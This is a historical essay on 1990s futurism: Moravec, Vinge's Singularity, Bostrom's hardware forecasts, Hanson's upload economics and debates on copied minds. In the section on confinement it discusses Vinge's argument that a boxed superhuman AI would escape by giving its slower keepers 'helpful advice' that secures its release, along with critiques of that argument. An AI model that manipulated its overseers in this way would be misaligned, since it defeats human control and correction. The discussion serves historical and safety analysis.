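Moravec ended the talk with the consolation that a future mind might occasionally think about a particular human, as people occasionally think about particular bacteria. If the mind were powerful enough, it could remember the person in such detail that the memory would amount to a simulation, in which the person would be "as alive as anywhere". As minds grew more powerful, they could replay all of human history many times, with variations, using even the tiniest part of their attention. Moravec concluded that the present moment is almost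 certainly one of these replays because, as he explained to Platt, the original happens at most once and there could be very many copies.

By Moravec's own figures, this would take little storage. About 10^11 people have ever lived. At 10^18 bits each, storing them all with their surroundings would take 10^29 bits, or one part in 10^25 of what the solar system could hold. There would be room for some historical work even in an economy that gave up simulated bodies as wasteful.

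It's less clear that the past can be recovered. In *Mind Children*, Moravec had suggested that computers might work the laws of physics backwards to reconstruct the dead. Penrose called this "a total misconception", because nobody could measure the present state of the world accurately enough. The 1992 talk avoids part of this objection by allowing replays that are "artistically enhanced" or invented. But an invented person with somebody's name is a poor substitute for that person's survival. The replay would also serve the purposes of the mind that ran it, which might include repeating a war or a plague.

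Moravec's claim that people are probably living in a replay has another weakness, because he based it on the number of atoms and stars in the universe. If the world is a fabrication, those numbers may describe only the fabrication, and they are weak evidence of what the real universe could hold.

### Weizenbaum's comparison and Fernhout's hydra

Joseph Weizenbaum, an emeritus professor of computer science at MIT, thought *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. Platt reports the comparison but gives no reasoning for it. It is unfair to Moravec in one respect, because he never proposed to harm anyone and expected many people to join the machines willingly. Weizenbaum may have been objecting to ranking beings by their fitness and treating the disappearance of the less fit as progress. That criticism would apply to Moravec even if he meant well.

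Paul Fernhout, who had spent nine months as a visitor in Moravec's laboratory in 1986 while Moravec was writing *Mind Children*, wrote a fuller reply. One of the staff there had told Fernhout that intelligent robots would make humans obsolete within about fifty years, and that this was a good thing. In *Will Mind Children Make People Obsolete?* (Fernhout, 2008), an essay written in about 1992, Fernhout argued against the idea of obsolescence using the hydra, a brainless freshwater animal about five millimetres long. The hydra has existed for tens of millions of years, and a brain might only make it harder for it to reproduce. Intelligence is one of many ways to survive, so the arrival of something more intelligent doesn't make other creatures obsolete. In Fernhout's worst case, set in the year 10,000, people live in the machines' civilization as cockroaches live in cities.

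The hydra survives because people have no use for what it needs. Fernhout conceded that humans and intelligent machines might compete more directly, and that even the hydra might not survive a "total reworking" of the Earth's water. Moravec's talk describes such a reworking, in which machines turn nearly every atom they can reach into memory, which would leave no unused places for hydras or people to live.

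Fernhout's other objection was that efficiency is only one standard, and that people have no duty to die because something else scores better on it. This holds however the competition turns out. What counts as "better" depends on a culture, and few human cultures would count their own extinction as an improvement. Fernhout also used natural selection to argue against Moravec. Groups that willingly gave up their way of life have disappeared or changed their minds, so the people who remain are the ones who resist. This makes it unlikely that most people would accept extinction without resisting, though it doesn't prove that their resistance would succeed.

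Fernhout had a personal reason for concern. At a 1988 AI conference, Fernhout presented a simulation of self-replicating robots and explained that vicious ones were easy to make but getting them to cooperate was much harder. Someone from the Army, which co-sponsored the conference, gave Fernhout a pat on the back and said to keep up the good work. Fernhout then stopped working on the program.

Fernhout didn't put this essay online until October 2008, so readers of alt.cyberpunk never had a chance to compare it with the talk. By then Fernhout had lowered the estimate of the likely wait for such machines from at least 5,000 years to fifty or even twenty. Bryan Bishop, who followed the Extropian lists, replied that the essay was "pretty weak" and that the Extropians had been thinking about these questions for decades.

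### Silence on alt.cyberpunk

Google's archive shows no replies to the 1992 post. Readers may have answered by private email or under another title, and the archive may have lost some messages.

Usenet had discussed Moravec before. Penrose's review set off arguments in 1990, mostly about whether machines could think or feel. On sci.nanotech that January, the moderator, J. Storrs Hall, wrote that Searle's view did not frighten him "as a candidate uploader". Alan Lovejoy, who worked at AT&T Paradyne in Florida, answered that a machine might behave exactly like a person without being conscious, and that nobody would be able to tell. In March a thread on comp.ai with the keywords "Penrose, Moravec" turned to mathematics. Radford Neal of the University of Toronto argued that if Penrose could reliably solve a problem no computer can solve, the laws of physics would have to go beyond computation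 too. In these two posts, nobody asked whether it would be good for machines to replace people.

The Extropians were a more natural audience. They printed "Pigs in Cyberspace" in issue 10 of *Extropy* in January 1993, according to Moravec's *Publications*, and More invited him to contribute *The Age of Robots* to the proceedings of their first conference the following year. Any debate on their mailing list is missing from the public record because the list was still private. Moravec had told the readers of alt.cyberpunk to expect a sequel to *Mind Children* in about a year, but the publisher cancelled it, as the reviewer Tom Easton explained in a message that Eugene Leitl forwarded to the list in *Moravec's Mind Age* (Leitl, 1997). Members already knew Moravec's ideas well when Robert Bradbury put another of his speculative pieces online in *Moravec article available* (Bradbury, 2000). Bradbury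 recommended it to newcomers but warned that it held "nothing much new for list oldies".

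## Vinge's 1993 essay: superhuman intelligence within thirty years

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction novelist, focused on machines overtaking people, whereas Moravec wrote mostly about what would happen next. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, he predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

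Vinge called this event the Singularity. The mathematician Stan Ulam had earlier recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann had meant ordinary progress, but Vinge's Singularity depended on the creation of minds greater than human ones. Without them, he expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

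### Four routes and a deadline

Vinge thought superhuman intelligence could arise in four ways:

1. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
2. A large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up" as a superhuman mind.
3. People might become so closely linked to their computers that the users themselves would count as superhuman.
4. Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

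Vinge saw the number of routes as a reason for confidence, but by his own account the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, so one obstacle could block all three. The steady improvement of hardware was also the main basis for his date. Charles Platt, who later interviewed Moravec for *Wired*, had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Vinge therefore gave specific years, writing that he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030.

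### Why change would run away

Vinge started from Good's intelligence explosion and added a comparison with evolution. Natural selection takes generations because changes are tested on living animals. People can imagine what a change would do and reject it if the result is bad, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such simulations much faster still would surpass people by as much as people had surpassed animals. Each new generation of minds would arrive sooner than the last. Vinge thought developments people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably happen in the next century.

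The comparison works better for problems that a mind can solve by thinking, such as those in mathematics and much of programming, than for drug trials or chip factories, where even a very fast mind has to wait for results. In *Which Singularity Don't You Want?*, a post to the newsgroup rec.arts.sf.written, Damien Sullivan (2005) raised another difficulty, that more intelligent beings are probably more complex and so may need all their extra intelligence just to improve themselves by the same amount again. Intelligence would then grow steadily instead of exploding.

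Vinge's belief that nobody could see past the Singularity came partly from writing fiction. According to Sullivan, Vinge wrote an early story about a chimpanzee with enhanced intelligence and wanted to follow it with one about an enhanced human. The editor John Campbell turned the idea down, saying, "You can't tell this story, and neither can anyone else." By 1993 Vinge thought that many science-fiction writers "felt an opaque wall across the future", and that the wall was getting closer.

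Novelists' difficulty in inventing characters cleverer than themselves doesn't prove that nobody can know anything about such characters. Sullivan pointed out that people might understand a world they could never have predicted. The economist Robin Hanson made a different argument on the Extropians list in July 1998. He imagined an ancestor in 1898 guessing the number, lifespan and religion of their descendants in 2098. Hanson argued that if his own guesses differed at all from the ancestor's, his should be better, even if he had only learned to allow for a wider range of possibilities. This shows that forecasts can improve, but a better forecast of something like body weight in 2098 does little to help predict what a superintelligence will do.

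Vinge thought life after the Singularity was partly predictable, and he made fairly specific predictions about it. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different quality. He suspected that a dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand years would still produce no human insight. He expected strongly superhuman minds to exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, copy and merge parts of themselves, and grow or shrink to suit the problem.

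### Whether anyone could stop it

Vinge allowed that the Singularity might never happen. He cited Penrose and Searle, who doubted that machines could have minds. He also described a workshop that the computer company Thinking Machines had held in August 1992, where most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of 1,000 of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people assumed, in which case the machines of 1992 might be ten billion times less powerful than the brain.

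Vinge expected that if the second minority was right, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because designers couldn't automate increasingly complex chip design. People would have very powerful computers, but none would ever wake up. Readers could check this prediction, and the levelling-off didn't happen.

Vinge doubted that governments could prevent the Singularity, writing that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a country that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

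This is a good argument against a ban by one country, but Vinge applied it even to a world in which every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it", where it is less convincing. He also held that a superhuman machine would be nobody's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. If so, whoever built it first would gain no advantage over their rivals, and frightened governments would have good reason to agree to stop and to inspect one another. His argument is stronger for the earlier steps, because each of them does give an advantage to whoever takes it, and he expected the final step to surprise even the researchers who took it.

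Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1997) argued more directly that there was no natural stopping point on the way to superintelligence where opponents could plausibly draw a line. Bostrom granted that strong political opposition might appear once machines approached the human level, but thought people would probably go ahead without any guarantee of safety, for profit, out of curiosity, or because some of them didn't mind machines gradually displacing humans.

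### Confinement and rules

Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology theorist, had proposed that people could confine superhuman machines and examine their results before using them. Vinge thought confinement could not work. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters whose minds ran a million times slower than their own. One day for the masters would be more than 2,700 years for the prisoner. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually think of "helpful advice" that would also lead to the prisoner's release.

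The escape depends on masters who follow advice they can't fully check. Masters who ignored all its advice would be safer, but they would have little reason to build the machine. A computer's owner can also slow it down or pause it while people study its last answer, which Vinge's jailers can't do. Vinge could have replied that a less careful rival would leave its machine running and get more out of it. The argument about confinement therefore depends partly on the argument about competition.

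Vinge used competition again to reject Asimov's laws and any other rules built into the machine's mind. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less capable than one without them, so people would prefer the more dangerous kind. This is plausible for rules that forbid actions, but less so for a machine that wants to help people, since it could put all its intelligence into helping. Vinge called this "Asimov dream" wonderful. He imagined a willing slave with 1,000 times its owner's capabilities, which could grant every safe wish and still have 99.9% of its time free. But he didn't explain why being willing should make it less capable.

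In version 1.1 of his paper, dated 10 December, Bostrom (1997) wrote only that the ways to contain the danger were "a contentious topic". In the revised text, the contentious topic is whether programmers could arrange a superintelligence's motivations to guarantee that it would obey people, or at least not harm them.

Vinge thought that if nobody could prevent or confine the Singularity, the result might be "pretty bad", and that human extinction might not be the worst outcome. He suggested that a superhuman mind could use human-level minds as components. Some of these minds might only process signals, while others might resemble people but have a single-minded dedication that would have put them in a mental hospital in 1993.

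Vinge set this against a principle he remembered from Good: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He admitted that it was hard to say what anyone would gain by following it. The principle gives a superintelligence a selfish reason to be kind to people only if the superintelligence expects to meet something stronger that will judge it by the same rule.

Even the best outcome, in which humans became their own successors and lived as long as the universe, troubled Vinge. He wrote that a mind that never grew would be more like a repeating tape than a person after a few thousand years, while one that kept growing might feel little kinship with the person it had once been. Moravec had described uploaded people trading away their humanity to save money, but in Vinge's essay people could lose it simply by living long enough.

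### Intelligence amplification and the Usenet "group mind"

Vinge thought small actions could still influence how the Singularity began. This led him to consider routes that most researchers were overlooking, which were forms of intelligence amplification (IA). He counted ordinary computer networks and interfaces among them. He argued that IA was probably much easier than AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind, and AI researchers would first have to understand those solutions. People were also already developing IA, mostly without realizing it. He thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test.

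He didn't want less money for AI. He wanted researchers to see interface and network design as equally profound, and suggested projects such as these:

- Chess tournaments could admit teams of a human and a computer, to find out whether they played better than either alone.
- Engineers could free people from the desk by giving them computer and network access wherever they were.
- "Decision support" programs, which usually gave advice like an oracle, could take guidance from their users as well.
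- Surgeons could connect computers directly to the brain. Even 100 bits per second would help stroke victims who otherwise had to pick words from menus. A connection through the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but only if surgeons could place an enormous number of electrodes very precisely.

Vinge thought the Internet was progressing fastest of all and might bring about the Singularity before anything else. He gave Usenet as an example, believing that the computer systems of the day "would break under the weight of their own complexity" without the advantage its "group mind" gave the people who maintained them. An administrator with a baffling fault could describe it in a newsgroup, where one of thousands of readers might already have fixed it.

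Newsgroup readers were thus, in a small way, already part of what Vinge was describing. By Bostrom's definition, though, such a group isn't a superintelligence, however many faults it can fix. He required a single intellect that is much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. He excluded companies and the scientific community because they do many things worse than one person, such as holding a real-time conversation. Vinge remained hopeful about networks. In *Vernor Vinge, online prophet*, an April 1999 Salon interview, he said the Net was removing the "frictions" that had kept people from working together, and agreed that open-source programming might be a sign of rising collective intelligence.

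Vinge had also hoped that intelligence amplification (IA) would be the safer route, since people would take part in the change themselves. By the end, he was sure only that it might give people more options. One early reader had warned him that it could create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge also thought that a mind built from scratch might be kinder, because humans carry millions of years of evolved aggression. In 1999, members of the Extropians list argued over the same choice, debating whether to upload people or build AI first.

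### How the essay spread

A notice on the first page allowed anyone to copy and distribute the essay, as long as they kept it complete. Readers could also get it from NASA's technical reports server. Moravec's website carried a shortened version, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which had appeared in *Whole Earth Review* that winter. This version lacks the remark about Usenet and the passage about the willing slave, so it is slightly gloomier and shows less of Vinge's interest in newsgroups. Vinge had also received help online while writing the essay. He couldn't find the source of Good's principle, and in his notes he thanked "the net" for pointers to related work and asked for more.

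By the late 1990s, members of the Extropians list could use the word "Singularity" without explaining it. In *Interesting Pieces of the Future*, a 1999 post, a 19-year-old member imagined an AI that was better than people at writing new AIs. Less than a day later, it had mastered nanotechnology and was "redecorating the planet on the molecular level". The next line reads "Vernor Vinge's Singularity occurs", and the forecast ends there because the writer's "crystal ball's warranty expires". Writers could use the term to stop thinking about what came next, although Vinge himself had continued for several more pages.

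Some people on the list were more cautious about prediction. In December 1996, Gregory Sullivan's *PREDICTION* reviewed earlier forecasts by a writer named Stine, which came with an illustration of a lunar colony that had a swimming pool, a zoo and a golf area. Sullivan approved of the lack of a date for the colony. He thought Stine might be more right than wrong in outline, and recommended the article especially to people who liked to attach dates to the singularity.

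Damien Sullivan started the rec.arts.sf.written discussion in November 2005, twelve years after the essay, so it is evidence of what the idea had become, not of how science-fiction readers first received it. Sullivan had noticed "something of a Singularity backlash". One regular had asked for optimistic near-future space stories with no Singularity. Sullivan replied that the word now had several meanings. Some people meant a "Technorapture", in which everyone on Earth is uploaded within hours. Others meant any future with nanotechnology and spare copies of people, even without superhuman minds. Still others meant intelligence that speeds up its own growth, or just the difficulty of writing about someone cleverer than the author. The first replies were mostly about novels.

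### The hardware argument

Vinge's date depended on an assumption he shared with Moravec and Bostrom, which was that machine minds would arrive fairly soon after computers matched the brain's processing power. The argument has four steps:

1. Estimate how many operations the brain performs per second.
2. Measure how fast computers are improving.
3. Work out when computers will reach the brain's figure.
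4. Assume that suitable software will exist by then or soon afterwards.

Bostrom worked through the first three steps most explicitly. He assumed that the brain has 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses, or connections, each. He also assumed that each synapse carries 100 signals per second, with 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10^17 operations per second, which he rounded to 10^17. He regarded this as an upper limit because large groups of neurons often fire together and so duplicate each other's work.

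Bostrom's lower figure was Moravec's estimate from the retina, which Moravec had raised from 10^13 operations per second in 1989 to 10^14 by 1997, or about 1,000 per neuron. Bostrom saw no reason to think that the retina is less efficient than the rest of the brain, so he took the lower figure seriously.

The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. Bostrom considered two doubling times for this speed, 12 months and 18 months. The table gives dates calculated from his figures.

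| Operations per second needed | Times the 1997 machine | Doublings | Date, at 12 months each | Date, at 18 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (Moravec) | 67 | 6.1 | Early 2004 | Early 2007 |
| 10^17 (Bostrom, rounded) | 67,000 | 16.0 | End of 2013 | About the start of 2022 |
| 2.5 × 10^17 (Bostrom, unrounded) | 167,000 | 17.3 | Spring 2015 | About the start of 2024 |

Bostrom gave 2004 to 2008 for the lower figure and 2015 to 2024 for the upper one, so he seems to have used the unrounded number for the later dates. The two estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of at least 1,000, but this moves the date by only ten to seventeen years. But Bostrom didn't trust the trend to hold for more than about fifteen years, and the dates for the upper figure fall after that.

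The fourth step is much harder to defend. Bostrom argued that hardware had been the main limit on AI, and quoted Moravec's history of the field. AI researchers had used $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, but by the late 1980s they were using $10,000 workstations. Computers had become cheaper about as fast as budgets had shrunk, so researchers had roughly the processing power of an insect for decades. Once ordinary machines became faster in the 1990s, programs began to read text and recognize speech. This history explains why AI had failed so far, but doesn't show that faster hardware would be enough.

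Bostrom expected researchers to develop the software by copying the brain's general way of learning. He thought the brain probably used only a few learning rules, and that the cortex, its outer layer, started out fairly uniform. When experimenters rerouted visual signals to the hearing area of newborn ferrets, for example, that area learned to respond to visual features. If the brain's organization comes mostly from experience, programmers wouldn't need to copy a vast inherited design. His "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough by about 2012.

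Vinge was more cautious about this step. He expected the software to need "lots of false starts and experimentation", and thought self-aware machines would probably arrive only after hardware was well ahead of the brain. In the Salon interview, he called software complexity the main obstacle. His new novel, *A Deepness in the Sky*, is set in a universe where nobody can solve very large software problems and computers never get beyond a certain level. Moravec, too, admitted in 1993 that AI's successes in imitating rational thought covered only about a millionth of the problem.

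### The forecasts in December 2026

The hardware forecasts were good. In a postscript from October 2005, Bostrom reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second, passing Moravec's figure within the predicted period. The American supercomputer Summit passed 10^17 in 2018. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, a restatement from 2000, Bostrom assumed slower progress but still expected computers to reach the upper figure before 2019. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary power in the 2020s. A graphics card for a home computer can now perform about 10^14 simple operations per second.

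But in the same 2005 postscript Bostrom noted that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. Hardware explains part of the delay. Bostrom had warned that researchers might have to wait up to another decade to use machines as powerful as the best supercomputers. A computer that matches the brain's speed would also need twenty years to learn what a person learns in twenty years. Getting the result in a month would take a machine 240 times faster, or about eight more doublings. Those doublings move the date for Moravec's lower figure from 2004–2008 to roughly 2012–2020.

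Bostrom was right that machines would learn from large amounts of data instead of rules typed in by hand. But he was wrong to doubt that backpropagation, a method that adjusts a network's connections to reduce its errors, would work for more than a few thousand artificial neurons. Engineers now use it to train networks with billions of connections, and they didn't first have to discover how the brain learns.

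Whether the forecasts of superhuman intelligence itself have come true depends on the definition. AI systems have solved famous mathematical problems that defeated people for generations, and they often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In those fields they arguably meet Vinge's looser standard, but they don't meet Bostrom's, which includes general wisdom and social skills. AI also does a growing share of AI research, but people still direct much of that work, and researchers disagree about whether it has started the runaway that Vinge expected.

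| Forecaster | Forecast | Date given | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not | By 2000 | Wrong |
| Moravec, 1989 | Supercomputer matches the brain, at 10^13 operations per second | About 2010 | Happened about ten years early |
| Moravec, 1989 | Personal computer does the same | About 2030 | Happened early |
| Vinge, 1993 | Means to create superhuman intelligence | By 2023 | Arguable |
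| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Right that it would not come before 2005; otherwise undecided |
| Bostrom, 1997 | Supercomputer reaches 10^14 | 2004 to 2008 | Right |
| Bostrom, 1997 | Supercomputer reaches 10^17 | 2015 to 2024 | Right |
| Bostrom, 1997 | Enough neuroscience to copy the brain's way of learning | About 2012 | Wrong, but engineers found another way |
| Bostrom, 1997 | Superintelligence | By 2033 | Undecided |
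| Moravec, 1998 | Cheap machines match the brain, at 10^14 | 2020s | Right |

Vinge's thirty years ended in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. That model wasn't superhuman in general, but it was built with the same basic approach, large networks trained by backpropagation, that produced the far stronger systems of 2026. Whether Vinge was right about the means depends on whether this approach will lead to superintelligence or still lacks an essential ingredient.

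Bostrom explained in 2008 that he had meant to outline the case for superintelligence by 2033, without denying that there was a case against it, and that he personally gave it less than a 50% chance. A December 1999 post to the Extropians list, *Re: Futurism not so hard after all?*, was bolder, putting the arrival of AI at around 2025 and assuming that by 2050 most people would have no job. The first date looks roughly right if "AI" means machines that can do a wide range of intellectual work, and it is too early to judge the second.

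The Extropians also collected forecasts about other technologies. The contents list in Reboil's *Extropy* includes "Future Forecasts", a feature in issue 15 (1995) whose seven contributors included Max More, Drexler, the novelist Gregory Benford and the futurist FM-2030. The questions covered indefinite human lifespans and self-reproducing machines that consume asteroids. Neither exists, so any forecast date before 2027 was wrong, and later dates cannot be judged yet.

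In *The Problem with Futurism* (1998), Hanson gave a reason to distrust dates from people in this position. Readers expected visionaries and science-fiction writers to exaggerate change and academics to play it down. Reporters didn't quote More when he said something moderate, and journals rejected Hanson's papers about big future changes. Hanson thought that "idea futures", markets in which people bet on such questions, might reward accuracy instead, if they were legal. Until then, he wanted communities that would discuss any prediction, however strange, but hold the arguments for it to a high standard.

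## Hanson's 1994 essay on uploads: joining the machines by being copied

Robin Hanson thought a good deal could be predicted about a future in which the new minds were copies of human ones, whereas Vinge thought nobody could predict what would follow the creation of superhuman minds. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) asked what would happen to population, wages and politics if people learned to copy brains into computers before they could write an artificial intelligence. The essay appeared in *Extropy*, and many of the discussions behind it took place on the Extropians list. Vinge, Moravec, Max More and Hal Finney all commented on drafts.

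In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec (1986) called uploading a solution to "the annoying certainty" that superintelligent machines would overtake people in everything. Hanson took the idea seriously and asked who would benefit from it.

### Copying a mind without understanding it

Hanson had spent nine years in AI research and suspected that designing a mind was one of the hardest tasks people would ever attempt. He thought uploading might be easier, for the same reason that porting software to a different kind of computer is easier than rewriting it. Someone who knows a program's language can translate it line by line without understanding what the whole program does. Similarly, researchers could scan a brain and run a model of it without understanding how it thinks, if they knew how each kind of small part, such as a synapse or a cell, responds to the signals it receives.

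If each part of the brain is modeled well enough, the whole model should behave like the original person. Hanson argued that good enough models must exist, because the brain's physics and chemistry are local and finite and its states survive small disturbances, but he admitted that they might be hard to find. Early uploads that got a detail wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotion, would probably go crazy or attempt suicide. The comparison with software also makes uploading seem a little easier than it is, because neuroscientists don't yet have the equivalent of a programming language manual for the brain.

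An upload could run much faster than a brain. Hanson calculated that an upload about 7 millimetres tall could think and move 260 times faster than a person while using 16 watts of power, and that it would "glow like Tinkerbell". Billions of such uploads could live in one high-rise building.

### How copying drives down wages

Hanson thought copying mattered more than speed. An upload deciding whether to make a copy is like a parent deciding whether to have a child, except that the copy starts out as a skilled adult. Uploads could therefore multiply as fast as factories could build hardware for them.

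Hanson's example was a contract lawyer who doesn't care whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to lend a copy of her the money for its own brain and body. She agrees if the copy could repay the loan and still have a life worth living. Her copies think as she does, so they accept similar offers, and the copying stops only when wages fall to the lowest level she would tolerate.

Some invented figures illustrate how far wages could fall. Suppose clients spend $100 million a year on contract lawyers, whatever the price, and 1,000 human lawyers share it. A copy costs $10,000 a year in hardware, power and loan repayments, and one upload would find life worth living on another $2,000 a year. Human lawyers quit when the wage drops below $40,000.

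| Lawyers at work | Yearly wage | Left for each copy after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 humans | $100,000 | $90,000 |
| 1,000 humans and 1,500 copies | $40,000 | $30,000 |
| 5,000 copies | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| 8,333 copies | $12,000 | $2,000 |

The trade now has eight times as many lawyers, all copies of one woman. If clients spent more, the number of copies would grow but the wage would stay at $12,000. A rival upload willing to work for $1,000 after costs would push the wage down to $11,000 and take over the trade.

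The argument depends on there being several such rivals. If only one suitable lawyer had uploaded, her copies could agree to stay scarce and keep their price high. Hanson granted this in a footnote and suggested elsewhere that some families of copies might limit their numbers to recover the cost of training. He also expected humans to last longer in jobs that need a body, such as janitorial work, than in jobs like programming.

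Low wages would then change what uploads were like. In Moravec's talk, uploaded people sold off parts of their minds to save money. Hanson's uploads couldn't do this, because nobody would understand a brain well enough to know which parts to remove. They would stay recognizably human, but those who valued life even when it was hard or short would be the most numerous. They would see a copy's death as something like being too drunk at a party to remember it. Few would raise children, because a child would be a worse investment than another copy of a trained adult.

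### Who gains, and what Hanson advised

In the example, clients get more than eight times as much legal work for the same money. About $83 million of the $100 million now goes to hardware makers, power companies and lenders. A human lawyer with shares in those businesses might do well, but one who owned nothing except a law degree has lost everything. More generally, Hanson claimed that total wealth would rise, so it was possible to make almost everyone better off. People with a broad mix of investments could stop working and still "get richer and richer".

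Hanson thought the copies would have no complaint either, since they preferred many poor copies to one rich one, much as parents accept the expense of children. But lenders would look for people with "extreme and pliable values", and Hanson feared that someone might use drugs or even torture to produce them, though he didn't advocate it. If the process selects workers for their willingness to accept hard lives, their consent is weak evidence that those lives are good.

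Based on his economic argument, Hanson advised people to hold their wealth in mutual funds or real estate rather than in their ability to work, and to sell shares in their future wages if possible. He said those who hoped to be copied should ask whether they learned quickly and could get along with people like themselves. Everyone else, he wrote, should get used to leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage".

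Hanson wanted researchers to hurry, because hardware would keep getting cheaper until the first upload arrived, and copies of the first few dozen people might then fill almost every job before anyone else could compete. He thought governments should tax uploads and compensate the losers instead of banning copying, but he noted that if each copy counted as a person, such a tax would take money from the poor and give it to the relatively rich.

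Hanson didn't think uploads were likely to seize power. He wrote that short people could kill all the tall people tonight but don't, because they have tall friends and because blond people might be the next victims. He therefore recommended letting uploads live, work and trade among ordinary people, and warned against taxing them especially heavily or treating them as property.

The comparison assumes two groups that mix easily and are about equally strong. Hanson's uploads would outnumber humans, and many would pay interest to a small class that didn't work. Friendship with humans would also be difficult for an upload running at 260 times human speed, since an hour's conversation would feel like nearly eleven days.

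### Merkle's billion-dollar brain scan

For evidence that anyone could scan a brain, Hanson cited Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Merkle (1989), in *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures*, estimated that within 10 to 20 years a project could map every connection in a human brain for about $1 billion. The plan went like this:

1. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 0.1 micrometres (millionths of a metre) across, so the images must show details a tenth of that size. A brain contains 1.3 × 10^21 cubes that small.
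2. A machine cuts the brain into about 70,000 slices, each one micrometre thick.
3. A thousand electron microscopes, at $500,000 each, photograph the slices from some 300 angles over three years.
4. Computers reconstruct the inside of each slice, trace the cells and keep only a "stick figure" of each one and its connections.

The last step would have cost $340 billion at 1989 prices. Merkle expected computing to become 100 times cheaper every decade, which would bring the cost down to $34 million in twenty years.

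Members of the Extropians list used the report to estimate when uploading would be possible. On 1 August 1999, Yudkowsky said it would come in 2040 at the current rate of progress, and recalled that Merkle had written "Manhattan Project, one person, 2040". The date mattered to his argument with den Otter, a member who wanted a group of people to upload at the same moment. Yudkowsky argued that AI would come first. Den Otter looked up the report and couldn't find 2040 in it.

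Yudkowsky (1999) conceded the point four days later in *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading*. On rereading Merkle's report, he also saw that it described a detailed wiring diagram, not a running mind, and so gave no date for uploading. Den Otter's second objection was that Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by about 2015. Yudkowsky agreed that uploading might follow four years later, which moved the date from 2040 to 2019. The forecast therefore depended far more on nanotechnology than on Merkle's calculations.

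Microscopes were already behind Merkle's schedule. Joe Strout, who had put Hanson's essay on the web in 1995, kept a set of pages about uploading. *The State of Current Technology* (Strout, 1997) gave about one square millimetre as the largest area that anyone could image. Merkle's slices measured 14 by 18 centimetres, about 25,000 times that area.

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) estimates that the raw images of a whole human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes), the same order of magnitude as Merkle's estimate of 10^22 bits, or 1.25 zettabytes. But according to the report, the largest piece of human brain that researchers have imaged in enough detail is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. They have fully checked the tracing of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells, although Merkle thought in 1989 that suitable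 tracing software was "close".

### Whether the copy is the same person

The motto of Strout's website was "Robots shall inherit the Earth; and they shall be Us". In *Mind Uploading Home Page*, Strout (2006) wrote that "the Central Issue" was whether the robots would really be us.

In 1986 Moravec had argued for what he called pattern identity, the view that a person is the pattern and process in the head and body, and the rest is "mere jelly". If the sentence "I am not jelly" appears in thousands of books, it is still only one message, and it lasts until the final copy is gone. On the opposing view, body identity, a machine that scans a traveller, destroys the body and builds a duplicate elsewhere has killed the traveller.

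Hal Finney defended pattern identity on the Extropians list for years. In July 1998, Finney asked Harvey Newstrom to imagine being an upload and to say which of these events would kill him:

1. Someone pauses the program and resumes it.
2. Someone pauses it and resumes it on another machine.
3. The computer has two of every part, working in step, and someone removes the spares.
4. Two separate computers run the program in step, and someone switches one off for good.

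Newstrom said the pause would kill him and the restart would "unkill" him. In the third case, he thought two copies of him were running and each would say "Kill the other one!" Finney then replaced the spare parts with wires and transistors of double thickness. Newstrom agreed that cutting these in half would kill nobody. But Finney could put a switchable divider down the middle of each wire. There seem to be two computers and two people when the divider is set to insulate, but only one of each when it is set to conduct. The current flows the same way in both cases, so Finney concluded that the number of copies wasn't well defined.

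This is a good objection to counting people by counting circuits, but it doesn't show that an original survives through a distant duplicate, because a distinction can be clear in extreme cases even if it is vague in intermediate ones. Newstrom simply replied that he didn't want to cease to exist, however Finney rearranged the example.

The year before, Newstrom had asked whether Finney would become a slave if he knew a copy of him was free, or take a pay cut if he knew a copy was still on full salary. Finney said no, because he and the copy would have different experiences and so would no longer be copies of each other. He would accept destruction only if someone made the copy while he was unconscious and the original never woke up.

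That answer is consistent, but copies in Hanson's economy start to diverge as soon as they begin work. Moravec, too, held that killing one of two copies that had spent a year apart would be murder. Even on their view, then, the 8,333 lawyers soon become 8,333 different people, and none has much reason to be consoled by the others' survival.

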